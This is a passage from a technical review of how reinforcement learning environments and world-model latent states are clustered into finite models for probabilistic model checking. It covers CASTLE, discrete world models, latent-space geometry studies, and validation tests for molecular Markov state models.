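The choice of features made a large difference. In Lunar Lander, two versions with different features had the same number of clusters and almost the same number of states, yet one landed more than twice as often. The size of a finite model is thus a poor guide to its quality. Discriminant analysis is the only automatic reduction in these experiments, and making the better features by hand required already understanding the task.

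The policies also improved with each increase in the number of clusters, which Tappler and colleagues set to 64, 128 and 256 in Mountain Car and to three values up to 128 in Cartpole. Larger models took longer to learn. At these sizes, aggregation error apparently still mattered more than counting error. In Mountain Car, CASTLE used about 490,000 steps, or about 1,350 for each of the 363 states.

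Tappler and colleagues compare those 490,000 steps favourably with the million used to train the Mountain Car agent. But that agent also provided the recorded episodes, so its training steps count toward the total unless a suitable agent already exists.

### A working policy is not a correct probability

These experiments support the claim that the finite model is accurate enough to yield a working policy. A safety analysis also requires the probabilities PRISM computes from the model to be close to the real ones. Tappler and colleagues do not compare the two. They report that 81% of the Lunar Lander episodes ended in a landing, but not the success probability PRISM calculated for that policy.

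The first claim can hold without the second, because choosing the best action only requires ranking the actions correctly. If the true success probabilities of two actions are 0.6 and 0.5, a model that gives 0.99 and 0.98 leads to the same choice as a perfect model. But under that model, a system that fails 40% of the time would appear to fail only 1% of the time.

PRISM's figure may even be too high because, like DQN, PRISM picks the highest of several uncertain estimates. For example, an action that was tried twice and succeeded both times gets a success probability of 1.

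Tappler and colleagues could have used the finite model to check whether the Lunar Lander policies are safe. Instead, they watched the episodes and report that neither policy crashes the rocket, and that unsuccessful episodes end with it hovering near the landing area. A model checker could compute the probability of a crash, but the label "bad" covers both crashes and timeouts, so crashes would need their own label. Comparing the computed probability with the share of crashes in fresh episodes would then test the second claim directly.

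An analyst could find the success rate of one fixed policy by counting successes, without a finite model. Mao and colleagues point out that an analyst can also use a learned model to answer further questions without new data and to evaluate policies nobody has run. Those answers are the hardest to check by counting.

Some applications depend less on accurate probabilities. A later conference version, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), adds a method for testing pairs of deep reinforcement learning agents. Muškardin explains that the finite model guides the agents to situations of interest, where the test compares how they perform. An inaccurate model may lead them to less revealing situations, but the failures are still real. The tests showed significant differences in how often the paired agents failed.

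### What relearning repairs

The recorded episodes come from one agent, and the policy that PRISM computes may visit different states or take different actions. Steps 5 to 7 address this by collecting data from the new policy. Tappler and colleagues ran 25 such rounds, except for Cartpole, where they ran 15. Four rounds were enough for a good policy in Acrobot with hand-made features, and eight were enough in Lunar Lander.

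Relearning works well for correcting undue optimism. If the model overrates an action, PRISM selects it, the action fails in the new episodes, and its estimate falls. This can take many rounds, as in the earlier braking example, where a log made coasting look safer than it was. Suppose the log contains 500 visits with each action and IOALERGIA does not separate the near state from the far one. The estimated crash probabilities are 0.01 for coasting and 0.30 for braking, so PRISM chooses coasting. Each round then adds 50 visits with coasting, of which 45.5% end in a crash. CASTLE keeps the old data, so the combined estimate for coasting rises slowly and passes 0.30 only after 19 rounds. If the policy brakes in the remaining six rounds, the estimate for braking falls to 0.24.

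PRISM now chooses the right action, but the model's probabilities are 0.24 for braking and 0.30 for coasting, while the true ones are 0.15 and 0.455. The combined data come from a mixture of the original agent and all the intermediate policies, and no single policy behaves like that mixture. To get the probability for the final policy, an analyst should stop changing the policy, collect new episodes, and estimate the transitions from those alone.

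Undue pessimism is harder to correct. If an action was tried once and failed, its estimated success probability is 0. PRISM's policy will avoid the action whenever an alternative looks better, so following that policy yields no new data to correct the estimate. CASTLE's controller may still choose the action at random occasionally, but nothing ensures that it does so often enough.

This one-sidedness matters a great deal for a `Pmax=?` query about failure, because relearning gathers data mainly about policies meant to succeed. More successful rounds yield fewer new failures.

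Relearning also leaves the clusters unchanged, because CASTLE maps new states to the existing centroids. IOALERGIA can split a cluster only by its history, so more episodes cannot recover details that the original reduction discarded.

### Training a small discrete model instead

Instead of clustering a continuous space, one can train a model that is finite from the start. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, including Tappler, propose this in the workshop paper *Neuro-Symbolic Planning under Uncertainty in Unknown Models* (2026). They start from the Dreamer design, whose discrete part alone has 32³² (about 10⁴⁸) possible values in DreamerV2. Their network, the Gumbel State Space Model, has far fewer possible values and also replaces the continuous memory h with a discrete one. It is named after the Gumbel-softmax method, which can train a network that makes random choices among finitely many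 options.

A program can then list every combination of discrete observation and memory, feed each one to the dynamics network with every action, and record the transition probabilities. This requires no clustering after training and no counting transitions, so the model checker checks the same model the network learned. That model may still not match the environment, because the encoder assigns many real situations to one discrete state and the network's probabilities can be wrong for any of them.

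Hudák and colleagues have so far tested only a prototype, and only on fully observable tasks. Some of the experiments left out the discrete memory. They report that the policies Storm computed for Cartpole were competitive with those of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but they give no figures. They describe the learned model as imprecise, so this is another case where a useful policy does not imply an accurate model.

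Training was unstable. Storm's policies are deterministic and may explore too little, and adding some random actions only partly helped. The encoder also tended to map everything to a few abstract states. Such a model can easily predict its own next state because there is little to predict, but it captures almost nothing about the environment.

A further experiment used images of handwritten digits, with actions that increase the digit, decrease it or leave it unchanged. Ten states would suffice, but the network had 256, and only about ten of them corresponded to clear images. The rest were blurred digits or mixtures of several. Hudák and colleagues saw little harm from this in their tests, since the model rarely entered those states. However, a model checker analyses every listed state, including those that correspond to nothing real, and the researchers warn that even a small probability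 of entering such states could be fatal for model checking.

Imagined rollouts also drifted from the expected sequence when the model ran on its discrete states alone. They followed the sequence when the network decoded each state into an image and encoded that image again. A model checker cannot do this, because it works only with the table of transitions.

Hudák and colleagues hope to give the learned model a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, meaning that its error stays below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, but they have not yet stated or proved a bound. In their tests on small MDPs written in PRISM's language, the network had trouble learning which states end an episode and which give a reward, because such states are rare in the data. This points to an obstacle for the guarantee, since unsafe states are often rare too.

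## What clusters of world-model latent states contain

None of the systems described so far clustered the latent states of a world model. The Atari agents' networks did not predict the next screen, and CASTLE clustered the states that its environments returned. Clustering may seem unnecessary for a Dreamer-type model, since part of the latent state is already discrete.

### Why a discrete latent state still needs clustering

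In DreamerV2, z consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which gives 32³² combinations. Listing them all at a billion per second would take about 5 × 10³¹ years. Hudák and colleagues say that a space this large is beyond both the practical and the theoretical limits of formal methods, and that the recurrent memory h makes the transition function hard to extract.

Listing only the combinations that occur in rollouts limits their number, since a million steps contain at most a million combinations. But if most of them occur only once, the counted transition frequencies are nearly all 0 or 1. The 1% uniform noise in DreamerV3 makes repeats rarer. With 32 variables of 32 values, it changes at least one variable in about 27% of steps, even if the network is otherwise certain of the next state. The next state also depends on the continuous vector h, which rarely takes exactly the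 same value twice.

Clustering reduces the latent space to a manageable number of states, but the analyst still has to choose which parts of the latent state to cluster. The network computes h from the previous step, so h contains no information about the current observation. An obstacle that has just come into view can therefore appear only in z. But the networks that use the latent state read both parts, so z need not duplicate the memory in h and may lack it.

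If the analyst includes z, k-means also weights all of z's variables equally, so a variable that encodes an imminent collision affects the clusters no more than one that encodes the colour of the floor.

### Mazes with walls of the same colour

*Cloning Deterministic Worlds* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined which situations a world model places close together. The environments were a 3×3 maze, a 9×9 maze and a fenced area in the game Minecraft, all with fixed layouts and no randomness. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right, and it sees only a first-person image. A path-planning algorithm with added noise generated the 5,000 trajectories in each dataset.

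The true state of such an environment consists of three numbers, the agent's coordinates x and y and its direction θ. Xia and colleagues compared two world models with the same architecture. One took its latent states from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The other, which they call the oracle, used the true position and direction. They gave both models the same actions and compared the predicted images with the real ones, pixel by pixel. Over 63 steps, the oracle's error stayed close to zero, while the VAE model's error grew quickly.

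Xia and colleagues conclude that the dynamics network is good enough and that the geometry of the latent space limits the predictions. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. True coordinates identify a place exactly, but two places in a maze can look the same, as the team acknowledges. The VAE's latent states may therefore be missing some information about location, as well as arranging it badly. A better distance measure can help if the information is badly arranged, but no clustering method can recover information that the latent states don't contain.

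Xia and colleagues then ran k-means with 20 clusters on the latent vectors and plotted each image at its true position on the map, coloured by cluster. With the VAE, images from a single cluster were scattered over distant parts of the map. They attribute this to the training objective, which gives similar vectors to similar images, such as two walls of the same colour in different places. In a related fault, some of the model's imagined rollouts showed a wall of one colour for thousands of frames, which they interpret as jumps between places that look alike.

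Their alternative, the Geometrically-Regularized World Model (GRWM), has an encoder that reads several recent images instead of one. It also adds two terms to the training loss, both computed on vectors p that the network has projected from the latent states and rescaled to length 1. The first is the average distance between vectors from the same short stretch of a trajectory, so minimising it pulls them together. On its own, this term would be smallest if all vectors were identical. The second term prevents that by pushing apart vectors from different trajectories:

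L = log E[exp(−2‖p − p′‖²)]

The exponential is 1 when p and p′ are identical and about 0.0003 when they point in opposite directions, so the loss is low only when the vectors are spread out. This approach is a form of temporal contrastive learning, which uses closeness in time to decide which vectors should be similar.

With GRWM, most clusters covered one connected region, such as a room or a corridor. The evidence is a set of coloured maps, with no numerical score. Xia and colleagues also measured how well a small network could predict the true position and direction from a latent vector. The table gives the mean squared error on held-out data.

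| Environment | VAE | GRWM |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 maze | 0.082 | 0.031 |
| 9×9 maze | 0.106 | 0.058 |
| Minecraft | 0.137 | 0.081 |

The errors fell by 41% to 62% but are still substantial. In the 9×9 maze, an error of 0.058 means a coordinate is typically off by 0.24, slightly more than the width of one cell, assuming the three numbers have similar errors and are scaled from −1 to 1 like the coordinates on the maps. Xia and colleagues also report that GRWM's image predictions remain far worse than the oracle's.

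### Finite models built on the two latent spaces

Xia and colleagues did not count transitions between clusters, but their maps suggest what a finite model would get wrong. Suppose a VAE cluster contains views of pink walls in two rooms that are 40 steps apart, and rollouts visit both rooms equally often. In each room, the agent alternates between facing the pink wall and facing a doorway. The two doorways look different, so each has its own cluster, and the doorway in room 2 is unsafe.

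The counts give a probability of 0.5 for moving from the pink cluster to each doorway. For an agent facing the pink wall in room 1, the finite model therefore gives a probability of 0.5 of reaching the unsafe doorway in one step and 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97, within ten steps. The true probability is 0 in both cases. For an agent facing the pink wall in room 2, the true probability of reaching the unsafe doorway in one step is 1, so the model's 0.5 is too low.

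This is aggregation error, and it occurs even if every recorded transition comes from the real maze. If the rollouts come from the world model, it can also jump between similar places, adding transitions that are impossible in the maze. This is world-model error. The same fault in the latent space can therefore cause both kinds of error.

Clusters that cover one connected region remove these shortcuts between distant rooms, but other errors remain. The maps show only x and y, so they do not show whether a cluster mixes facing directions. In the middle of an east–west corridor, "forward" leads east or west depending on which way the agent faces. If a cluster contains equal numbers of east-facing and west-facing states, the finite model gives each move a probability of 0.5.

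Even perfect knowledge of the state would not be enough. In the ten-cell corridor, ε was 0.8 even though the position was known exactly and each cluster was a connected block. The oracle predicts images well because it keeps the exact coordinates, but a finite model that clustered those coordinates would discard the differences within each cluster.

GRWM's first loss term pulls together latent states that are close in time, which can also make safety labels less reliable. The moment before a collision and the collision itself may be only one step apart, but they need different labels. These experiments contained no unsafe states, so they do not show how large this effect is.

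### Clusters that guide exploration

Distance in time also shapes the clusters in CE², a system from *Exploring the Edges of Latent State Clusters for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Cui and Zhu, 2024). CE² uses a Dreamer-type world model to teach simulated robots to reach many different goals, and it clusters latent states to decide where the robot should explore next.

A separate network estimates D(s₁, s₂), the number of steps from s₁ to s₂ as a fraction of the length of an imagined rollout. CE² trains the latent space so that the squared distance between two states is close to the average of D(s₁, s₂) and D(s₂, s₁). States that the current policy can easily reach from each other should therefore be close together.

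This average does not show whether one direction is easier than the other. Suppose a robot can knock a block off a table in a tenth of a rollout but cannot put it back, so D is 0.1 one way and 1 the other. The average is 0.55, the same as for two states where moving between them takes 0.55 of a rollout in either direction. The distance used for clustering therefore treats both pairs alike, although transition counts would distinguish them.

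CE² clusters the states with a Gaussian mixture model whose components all have the same variance. It chooses the initial centres by picking a random state, then repeatedly adding the state farthest from those already chosen. This makes rare, distant states more likely to start with their own cluster than choosing every centre at random would. CE² updates the clusters as the policy improves, so an analyst would have to freeze them before counting transitions.

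To choose a goal, CE² draws 1,000 points from the mixture and keeps those with the lowest probability density, which tend to lie at the edges of clusters. It uses the world model to simulate travelling to each of these points and picks the one expected to yield the most new information. The robot then tries to reach that goal in the environment and explores from wherever it ends up.

Duan and colleagues tested CE² on six tasks, including mazes, walking, stacking blocks and rotating objects in a robotic hand. CE² reached goals more often than two earlier exploration methods in five tasks and about as often in the sixth. A version given information about the test goals during training stacked three blocks in more than 90% of attempts, while three alternatives succeeded in fewer than 40%.

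These results show that the clusters are useful for choosing goals. The experiments do not test whether states in one cluster lead to the same next clusters, and the team reports no transition probabilities. Success depended little on the number of clusters, although that number would strongly affect a finite model. L3P, one of the alternatives, is closer to a finite model because it connects cluster centres in a directed graph and searches the graph for a route. But Duan and colleagues judge it by task success too.

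### How the training objective limits what clusters can separate

In both studies, the clusters depended on what the network had learned to represent. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026), a conceptual preprint, arranges world models along a spectrum according to what their latent states must retain. At one end, the state must retain enough to reconstruct every pixel. Further along, it needs only what matters for rewards and decisions.

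Training a world model to reconstruct images favours features that cover many pixels. In a 64 × 64 image, a four-pixel obstacle covers about 0.1% of the image, while a wall may cover half. If the network has limited capacity, it can reduce its error much more by encoding the wall's colour accurately than by encoding the obstacle. K-means may then separate states by wall colour and group states with and without the obstacle together.

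Kim places MuZero closer to the other end of the spectrum. MuZero, a game-playing system, learns to predict rewards, values and its own choice of actions, and does not reconstruct images. Its training therefore doesn't encourage it to record irrelevant colours, but it can also fail to encourage recording facts that a safety label needs. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward for each parcel and no penalty for scraping a parked car. If its future rewards and best actions are the same with or without the scrape, training does not encourage the network to distinguish the two situations. A cluster can then contain both, and an analyst cannot reliably label it "scraped" or "not scraped". Training the model to predict scrapes as well would encourage it to keep them apart.

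According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), Dreamer's latent states must allow the model to reconstruct observations, predict rewards and predict whether the episode continues. Predicting continuation helps with safety labels if failures end the episode. A collision that does not end the episode influences training only if it affects the image or the rewards.

Hudák and colleagues' encoder tends to use only a few states, which they link to observations that consist of only a few numbers. Reconstruction strongly influences training on images, but with so little to reconstruct, the objective of making the next state easy to predict can dominate.

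In principle, a single latent state could serve all these purposes. Kim notes that the exact probability distribution over the environment's true states, given everything observed so far, is enough to predict observations and compute optimal values when the environment's probabilities and rewards are known. The distribution also gives the probability that the current state is unsafe. Recurrent world models only approximate this distribution, and clustering discards some of the information in that approximation.

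### Eight symbols for a video model

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) examined V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video by predicting the latent vectors of hidden regions instead of their pixels. Liu left the model unchanged and trained a small network to replace each of the model's latent vectors with one of eight symbols. The method resembles k-means, since each vector gets the symbol with the nearest centre and each centre moves towards the average of the vectors assigned to it.

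The data consisted of 48 short videos of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching. V-JEPA 2 produced 1,568 vectors per video, each covering a small patch of the picture over two frames. Liu represented each video by its most common symbol. Only five of the eight symbols were in use after training, and one of them dominated in every category.

Liu compared three pairs of categories and reports that the symbol carries 0.036, 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about the category, out of a theoretical maximum of 3 bits. Identifying one of eight equally likely symbols takes 3 bits, but a symbol can provide at most 1 bit about which of two equally common categories is present. The published figures also appear to be in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The table gives values recalculated from Liu's rounded symbol shares, and how often the best guess based on the symbol would be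 right.

| Categories compared | Share of the dominant symbol | Information | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery and bowling | 100% and 90% | 0.052 bits | 55% |
| Kite flying and high jumping | 90% and 100% | 0.052 bits | 55% |
| Marching and archery | 70% and 100% | 0.169 bits | 65% |

Chance accuracy is 50%, so the symbols provide little information about the category. Liu reports p-values below 0.0002 for all three comparisons, but acknowledges that the tests treat patches from the same video as independent. With ten videos per category, a 10% share is one video. Fisher's exact test on whole videos would give p = 0.21 for marching versus archery and p = 1 for the other two pairs.

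The categories are also imperfect proxies for the physical properties that Liu wanted to study. Archery and bowling stand for different grips, but archery usually takes place outdoors and bowling indoors. The paper is a single-author preprint on what Liu describes as the first of four stages, and it is weak evidence about what V-JEPA 2 represents. Liu plans to use 32 or 64 symbols next, which may capture more distinctions.

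The dominant symbol would be a serious problem for a finite model, for the same reason that an encoder using only a few states would be. Liu's videos also contain no record of actions, so counting transitions between symbols would produce a Markov chain instead of an MDP. Kim points out that passive observation alone does not determine what would have happened under different actions.

### How close existing work comes to model checking

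None of these three studies passed its clusters to a model checker. The May 2026 review of related work by Hudák and colleagues mentions no system that clusters the latent states of Dreamer or MuZero and checks the result, but it is a short review in a workshop paper, so such a system may still exist.

Hudák and colleagues replaced Dreamer's latent space with a smaller discrete one. They also propose a variant closer to the clustering procedure. An autoencoder would convert observations into discrete codes, and IOALERGIA, the algorithm that CASTLE uses, would learn an MDP from the sequences of codes. They have not yet reported results for this variant.

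The review also describes approximate model-based shielding, which uses a world model similar to DreamerV3 to make an agent safer. The method estimates what will happen by simulating rollouts in the world model, so it needs no finite model and has no aggregation error. If the probability of failure in the world model is 0.01, then 10,000 independent rollouts estimate it with a standard error of about 0.001. Errors in the world model still affect the estimate, as they do with clustering.

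A finite model is better than simulation for finding the largest probability of failure under any policy, because simulation would have to search for the worst policy. But the result applies only to policies whose action distribution is determined by the current abstract state and the history of abstract states, and its accuracy is limited by the quality of the clusters.

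## Molecular simulation: Markov state models and their tests

For more than twenty years, computational chemists have clustered simulated states and counted the transitions between clusters. They simulate a molecule by computing the motion of its atoms in tiny time steps, and a process such as protein folding can take billions of steps. A Markov state model (MSM) summarises these simulations as a Markov chain, which has no actions and whose states are clusters of configurations (arrangements of the atoms). The simulated forces are approximate, so the simulation approximates the real molecule much as a world model approximates its environment.

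In *Markov models of molecular kinetics*, Prinz, Wu and colleagues (2011) describe how to build and validate Markov state models. They explain that each simulation only has to be long enough to reach equilibrium within a cluster. Many short simulations can therefore yield a model of processes that take far longer than any one simulation.

### From atoms to clusters

*Markov State Models: To Optimize or Not to Optimize* describes a standard pipeline. The analyst converts each configuration into features, reduces these to a few coordinates with a linear method called tICA, clusters the reduced data with k-means, and counts transitions between clusters. tICA keeps the directions that change most slowly, whereas principal component analysis keeps those that vary most. For example, if one end of a molecule flaps widely every few picoseconds and a small hinge opens once a microsecond, tICA favours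 the hinge motion even though the flapping is larger.

*VAMPnets for deep learning of molecular kinetics* (Mardt, Pasquali and colleagues, 2017) replaced the whole pipeline for building a Markov state model with one neural network, because a poor decision at any step of the pipeline can cause large errors. A VAMPnet maps a configuration directly to the states of the Markov model. It trains on pairs of configurations separated by a fixed time, and its score rises when the earlier state carries more information about the later one. Mardt and colleagues report results as good as or better than those of the best existing methods.

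This training objective also avoids a problem that Hudák and colleagues had with their discrete world model, whose encoder tended to use only a few states. *Machine Learning for Molecular Dynamics on Long Timescales* (2018) notes that minimising prediction error in a latent space can lead to trivial encodings. An encoder that assigns everything to one state gets the lowest possible VAMP score.

### Implied timescales and the Chapman–Kolmogorov test

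Chemists usually choose a lag τ and count transitions between the cluster a molecule is in at one time and the cluster it is in exactly τ later, rather than between consecutive simulation steps. These counts give a transition matrix T(τ). *Markov state models revisited* (Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman, 2026) says the lag should ideally be much longer than the time it takes for a molecule's motion to stop depending on where it entered a cluster, and much shorter than the time it then takes to leave. The paper adds that there may be no single lag that meets both conditions.

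The usual way to choose a lag is to plot the implied timescales. In the one-step model of the ten-cell corridor, an agent that starts in A has probabilities 1, 0.8, 0.68 and 0.608 of being there after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps. The difference from the long-run share of 0.5 shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each time. This factor is an eigenvalue λ of the matrix, and the corresponding implied timescale is

t = −τ / ln|λ(τ)|

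which is the time in which the difference shrinks to about 37% of its size. If the clusters really formed a Markov chain, the eigenvalue at lag kτ would be λᵏ. The factor k would then cancel, and t would be the same at every lag. In practice, analysts look for the lag at which the slowest timescales level off.

The Chapman–Kolmogorov test compares the model's predictions with later counts. A Markov chain satisfies

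T(kτ) = T(τ)ᵏ

so the analyst counts transitions at the longer lag kτ and compares them with the k-th power of the matrix for lag τ. The table applies both tests to the corridor.

| Lag in steps | Counted chance of moving from A to B | Chance from powers of the one-step matrix | Implied timescale in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 1.86 |
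| 4 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 7.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.46 | infinite |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | infinite |

The corridor model fails both tests. The timescale never levels off, and from lag 2 onwards the counted probabilities differ from the predicted ones. Neither test requires knowing the individual cells, so an analyst could find the fault from the recorded clusters alone.

A model built at lag 5, however, passes the Chapman–Kolmogorov test exactly. The agent changes cluster every five steps, whichever cell it starts from, so powers of T(5) match the counts at lags 10, 15 and so on. The longer lag removes the aggregation error, but the model no longer describes what happens over three steps.

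A long lag can also hide short visits. If only cell 8 is unsafe and the agent starts in cell 1, sampling every fifth step records cells 1, 6, 1, 6 and never cell 8. Aristoff and colleagues note that, in general, T(τ) does not capture visits between the two sampled times. For a safety question, the analyst can keep a rollout in the unsafe state once it enters, so that the next sample records the failure.

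### A peptide in a thousand clusters

Prinz and colleagues tested a model of MR121-GSGS-W, a chain of five amino acids with a fluorescent dye attached. Their simulation covered roughly 2.5 microseconds, about 100 times the slowest implied timescale of 25 nanoseconds. They picked 1,000 configurations at equal time intervals as cluster centres and assigned each remaining configuration to the nearest centre, measuring distance by the positions of all atoms.

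They also tried 10 and 100 clusters and two other ways of placing the cluster centres. At long lags, the two slowest timescales always approached about 25 and 10 nanoseconds, and with more clusters they did so at shorter lags. Results for other systems are more sensitive to modelling choices. *A critical perspective on Markov state model treatments of protein–protein association* (He, Paul and Roux, 2021) reports that the choice of features and simulation method can significantly affect the quality of an MSM.

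For the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, Prinz and colleagues used a lag of 2 nanoseconds and combined the 1,000 clusters into six long-lived groups. For each group, they computed the chance that a molecule starting there would be in the same group at later times, up to 100 nanoseconds. The prediction for 100 nanoseconds uses the 50th power of the transition matrix. The prediction agreed with the simulation within statistical uncertainty for all six groups.

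This is a harder test than the fidelity scores of the text classifiers, because the model receives only the starting group. But its predictions were compared with the same simulation that supplied the transition counts, not with a laboratory measurement. The agreement is also weak evidence about individual clusters. A simulation of 2.5 microseconds contains only about 1,250 separate intervals of 2 nanoseconds, or just over one per cluster. Overlapping intervals give more counts, but these are not independent. Prinz and colleagues recommend comparing groups because single entries of a large matrix can be very uncertain.

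### Choosing the number of clusters

The VAMP-2 score, which Mardt and colleagues' network can use for training, also compares clusterings. For ordinary clusters it comes to

R = Σᵢⱼ C(i, j)² / [p(i) · q(j)]

where C(i, j) is the share of all recorded transitions that go from cluster i to cluster j, p(i) is the share that start in i, and q(j) is the share that end in j. If the current cluster says nothing about the next one, R is 1. At lag 1, the corridor scores 1.36 with two clusters, 2.5 with five clusters of two cells, and 10 with every cell separate.

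The score also rises when extra clusters fit noise. If 1,000 recorded transitions start in 1,000 different clusters and end in 1,000 different clusters, R is 1,000, even if the data are random. Cross-validation corrects for this. The analyst divides the simulations into, say, five parts, builds the clusters from four of them and finds the m slowest motions. The analyst then measures on the fifth part how strongly those motions persist over the lag, repeats this with each part held out in turn, averages the scores, and picks the number of clusters with the highest average.

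A motion that was only noise in the first four parts will not persist in the held-out fifth. The held-out part must consist of whole simulations, because neighbouring frames of one simulation are nearly identical. The lag and m must also be the same for every candidate, since motions persist less over a longer lag.

Published studies often choose the number of clusters less formally. *Determining Sequence-Dependent DNA Oligonucleotide Hybridization and Dehybridization Mechanisms Using Coarse-Grained Molecular Simulation* ran k-means on 10 million frames for each DNA sequence. The VAMP-2 score hardly changed between 100 and 1,000 clusters, so the team used 200. *Decoding the Conformational Selective Mechanism of FGFR Isoforms*, a study of a protein family, used 100 clusters, favoring models whose timescales were as long as possible and did not depend on the lag.

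Prinz and colleagues show that clustering makes the slow eigenvalues too small, and so the timescales too short. This is a sound reason to prefer clusterings that give longer timescales, but the result holds only when there is no error from counting transitions. With limited data, the longest of many estimated timescales tends to be too long.

### The bound of Sarich, Noé and Schütte

Sarich, Noé and Schütte (2010), in *On the Approximation Quality of Markov State Models*, prove a bound on the aggregation error. Let T be the true dynamics over one lag, P the dynamics of the MSM, and Q the operation that keeps each cluster's total probability but spreads it inside the cluster in the long-run proportions. The error after k lags is

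E(k) = ‖QTᵏQ − Pᵏ‖

This is the largest difference between the true and the predicted distribution over clusters, in a norm that weights configurations by their long-run shares. The bound is

E(k) ≤ min(2, C) · λ₁ᵏ

C = (mδ + η) · [√m · (k − 1) · δ + η(1 − ηᵏ⁻¹)/(1 − η)]

where λ₁ is the eigenvalue of the slowest motion and m is the number of slow motions that the analyst wants to capture.

The quantity δ measures how well the clusters capture these motions. Each slow motion has an eigenfunction, which might be nearly constant in two stable regions and change steeply at the barrier between them. Replacing an eigenfunction with its average in each cluster introduces an error, and δ is the largest such error among the m functions. It is near 0 if every one of these functions is almost constant within each cluster, and it can't exceed 1. The other quantity, η, is the size of the largest neglected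 eigenvalue divided by λ₁. It shrinks as the lag grows, because fast motions decay faster.

In one example from Sarich and colleagues, a particle hops between two wells, and m = 1. At lag 0.1, λ₁ is 0.98 and η is 0.2. If δ is 0.05, the bound on the error at time 5 is 0.25. At lag 0.5, η is 0.0003 and that bound falls to 0.008.

Refining the clusters can also reduce δ, depending on where they are refined. In the same example, dividing the line into more equal intervals sometimes increased δ. Placing new borders where they reduced δ the most always helped, and these borders collected around the barrier. In a similar two-well system, Prinz and colleagues needed a lag of about 2,000 steps to estimate the slowest timescale to within 3% with two clusters, about 1,500 with ten equal intervals, and only 500 with six clusters concentrated near the barrier. K-means tends to concentrate clusters in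 the wells instead, because most configurations lie there.

The bound has a weakness for rare events. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it implies that for a start in cluster i, the error in the probability of being in cluster j after k lags is at most

E(k) · √(μⱼ / μᵢ)

where μᵢ and μⱼ are the clusters' long-run shares. Suppose the starting cluster has a share of 25% and an unsafe cluster 0.01%. With E(k) = 0.008, the error is at most 0.00016. That looks small, but it is larger than the unsafe cluster's own share of 0.0001, so the model could miss the cluster entirely and still satisfy the bound.

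The theorem also assumes that the molecule starts in the long-run proportions within its cluster, so it does not cover a start in one particular configuration. It concerns where the system is after k lags, so to get a reachability probability from it, the analyst would have to hold the system in the unsafe states once it enters them. Then, if failure is always possible, every safe state has a long-run share of zero, and a norm weighted by long-run shares ignores everything that happens before the failure.

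The bound is hard to use as a certificate even for molecules. Sarich and colleagues acknowledge that δ and the eigenvalues can usually only be estimated, that the theorem does not cover counting error, and that controlling the total error needs further research.

### Bias that more data does not remove

Aristoff and colleagues show that a standard MSM can misjudge how long it takes to reach a target, even with infinite data. In their example, a walker moves along a row of eight positions. At each step it goes left, right or stays put, each with probability 1/3, and it also stays put if a step would take it off the row. Neighbouring positions form four clusters.

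The MSM gives the correct long-run share of 1/4 for each cluster, but it underestimates how long a walker takes to cross them. A walker that has just entered the first cluster from the right takes 60 steps on average to reach the last cluster, while the MSM gives 36. A walker that has just entered a cluster from the left is at its left edge and can easily step back out. The MSM treats the walker as equally likely to be at either position, so it predicts progress that is too fast. The Chapman–Kolmogorov test would reveal the problem. Direct counting gives a 0.78 chance that a walker in the first cluster is there two steps later, while squaring the transition matrix gives 0.72.

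Aristoff and colleagues fix this by using visitation weights suited to the quantity being estimated. They estimate a second matrix from data in which the walker restarts in the first cluster whenever it reaches the last. In such data, the last cluster has a share of 1/61, which gives the correct mean time of 61 − 1 = 60 steps. With both matrices, they can also correct the probability of reaching one cluster before another. For a walker in the second cluster, the probability of reaching the last cluster before the first is 0.30, while the standard MSM gives 0.33.

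For a world model, the equivalent would be rollouts that restart from the initial situation after every failure. The method would then give the correct mean time to failure for that policy. Aristoff and colleagues do not correct the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, which most safety requirements specify.

### What carries over to world models

Both tests apply directly to a world model under one fixed policy. They require only the sequence of clusters, and imagined rollouts take little compute, so an analyst can run the tests on new rollouts that were not used for the transition counts. The advice to put more clusters where the future changes quickly also applies.

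The assumption of reversibility does not carry over from molecules to world models. A molecule in equilibrium satisfies detailed balance, meaning that it moves from one configuration to another as often as it moves back. Prinz and colleagues explain that if a molecule moved around a loop of configurations more often in one direction than the other, it could drive a machine on heat alone, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. They therefore recommend estimating a transition matrix that satisfies detailed balance.

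Agents often make changes they do not reverse, such as when a robot knocks over a glass. If we divide the corridor into five clusters of two cells, the agent stays in its cluster with probability 0.5 and moves forward with probability 0.5. The most likely matrix with detailed balance would give 0.5 for staying and 0.25 each for moving forward and back, although the agent never moves back. An analyst who uses chemistry software on a world model should therefore switch off the detailed-balance option. The theory behind the bound is similarly limited, since Sarich and colleagues guarantee its assumptions for reversible processes that mix well enough. The corridor does not meet these assumptions because its motion never dies out. The VAMP-2 score can still be used because it does not require detailed balance.

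Molecular models also benefit from well-separated timescales. Suppose a molecule stays in a cluster for a microsecond, but after a nanosecond its motion no longer depends on where it entered. A lag of 30 nanoseconds is then long enough for that dependence to fade and short enough that the molecule is usually still in the cluster. Some molecules lack this separation. *Probing the Nanosecond Dynamics of a Designed Three-Stranded Beta-Sheet* found no large gap between fast and slow motions at any lag from 8 to 240 nanoseconds. A driving agent that constantly reacts to traffic may have no such gap either.

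Actions make a longer lag much harder to use. In an MDP, the controller can choose a new action at every step, so a five-step transition depends on a sequence of five actions. With three actions, there are 3⁵ = 243 sequences, each requiring its own counts. The analyst could instead hold each action for five steps, but the model checker's worst-case result would then not cover policies that react faster. The Chapman–Kolmogorov test can compare the counted outcome of a sequence such as "left, left, right" with the product of the three one-step matrices, but passing it for some sequences does not show that the others would pass.

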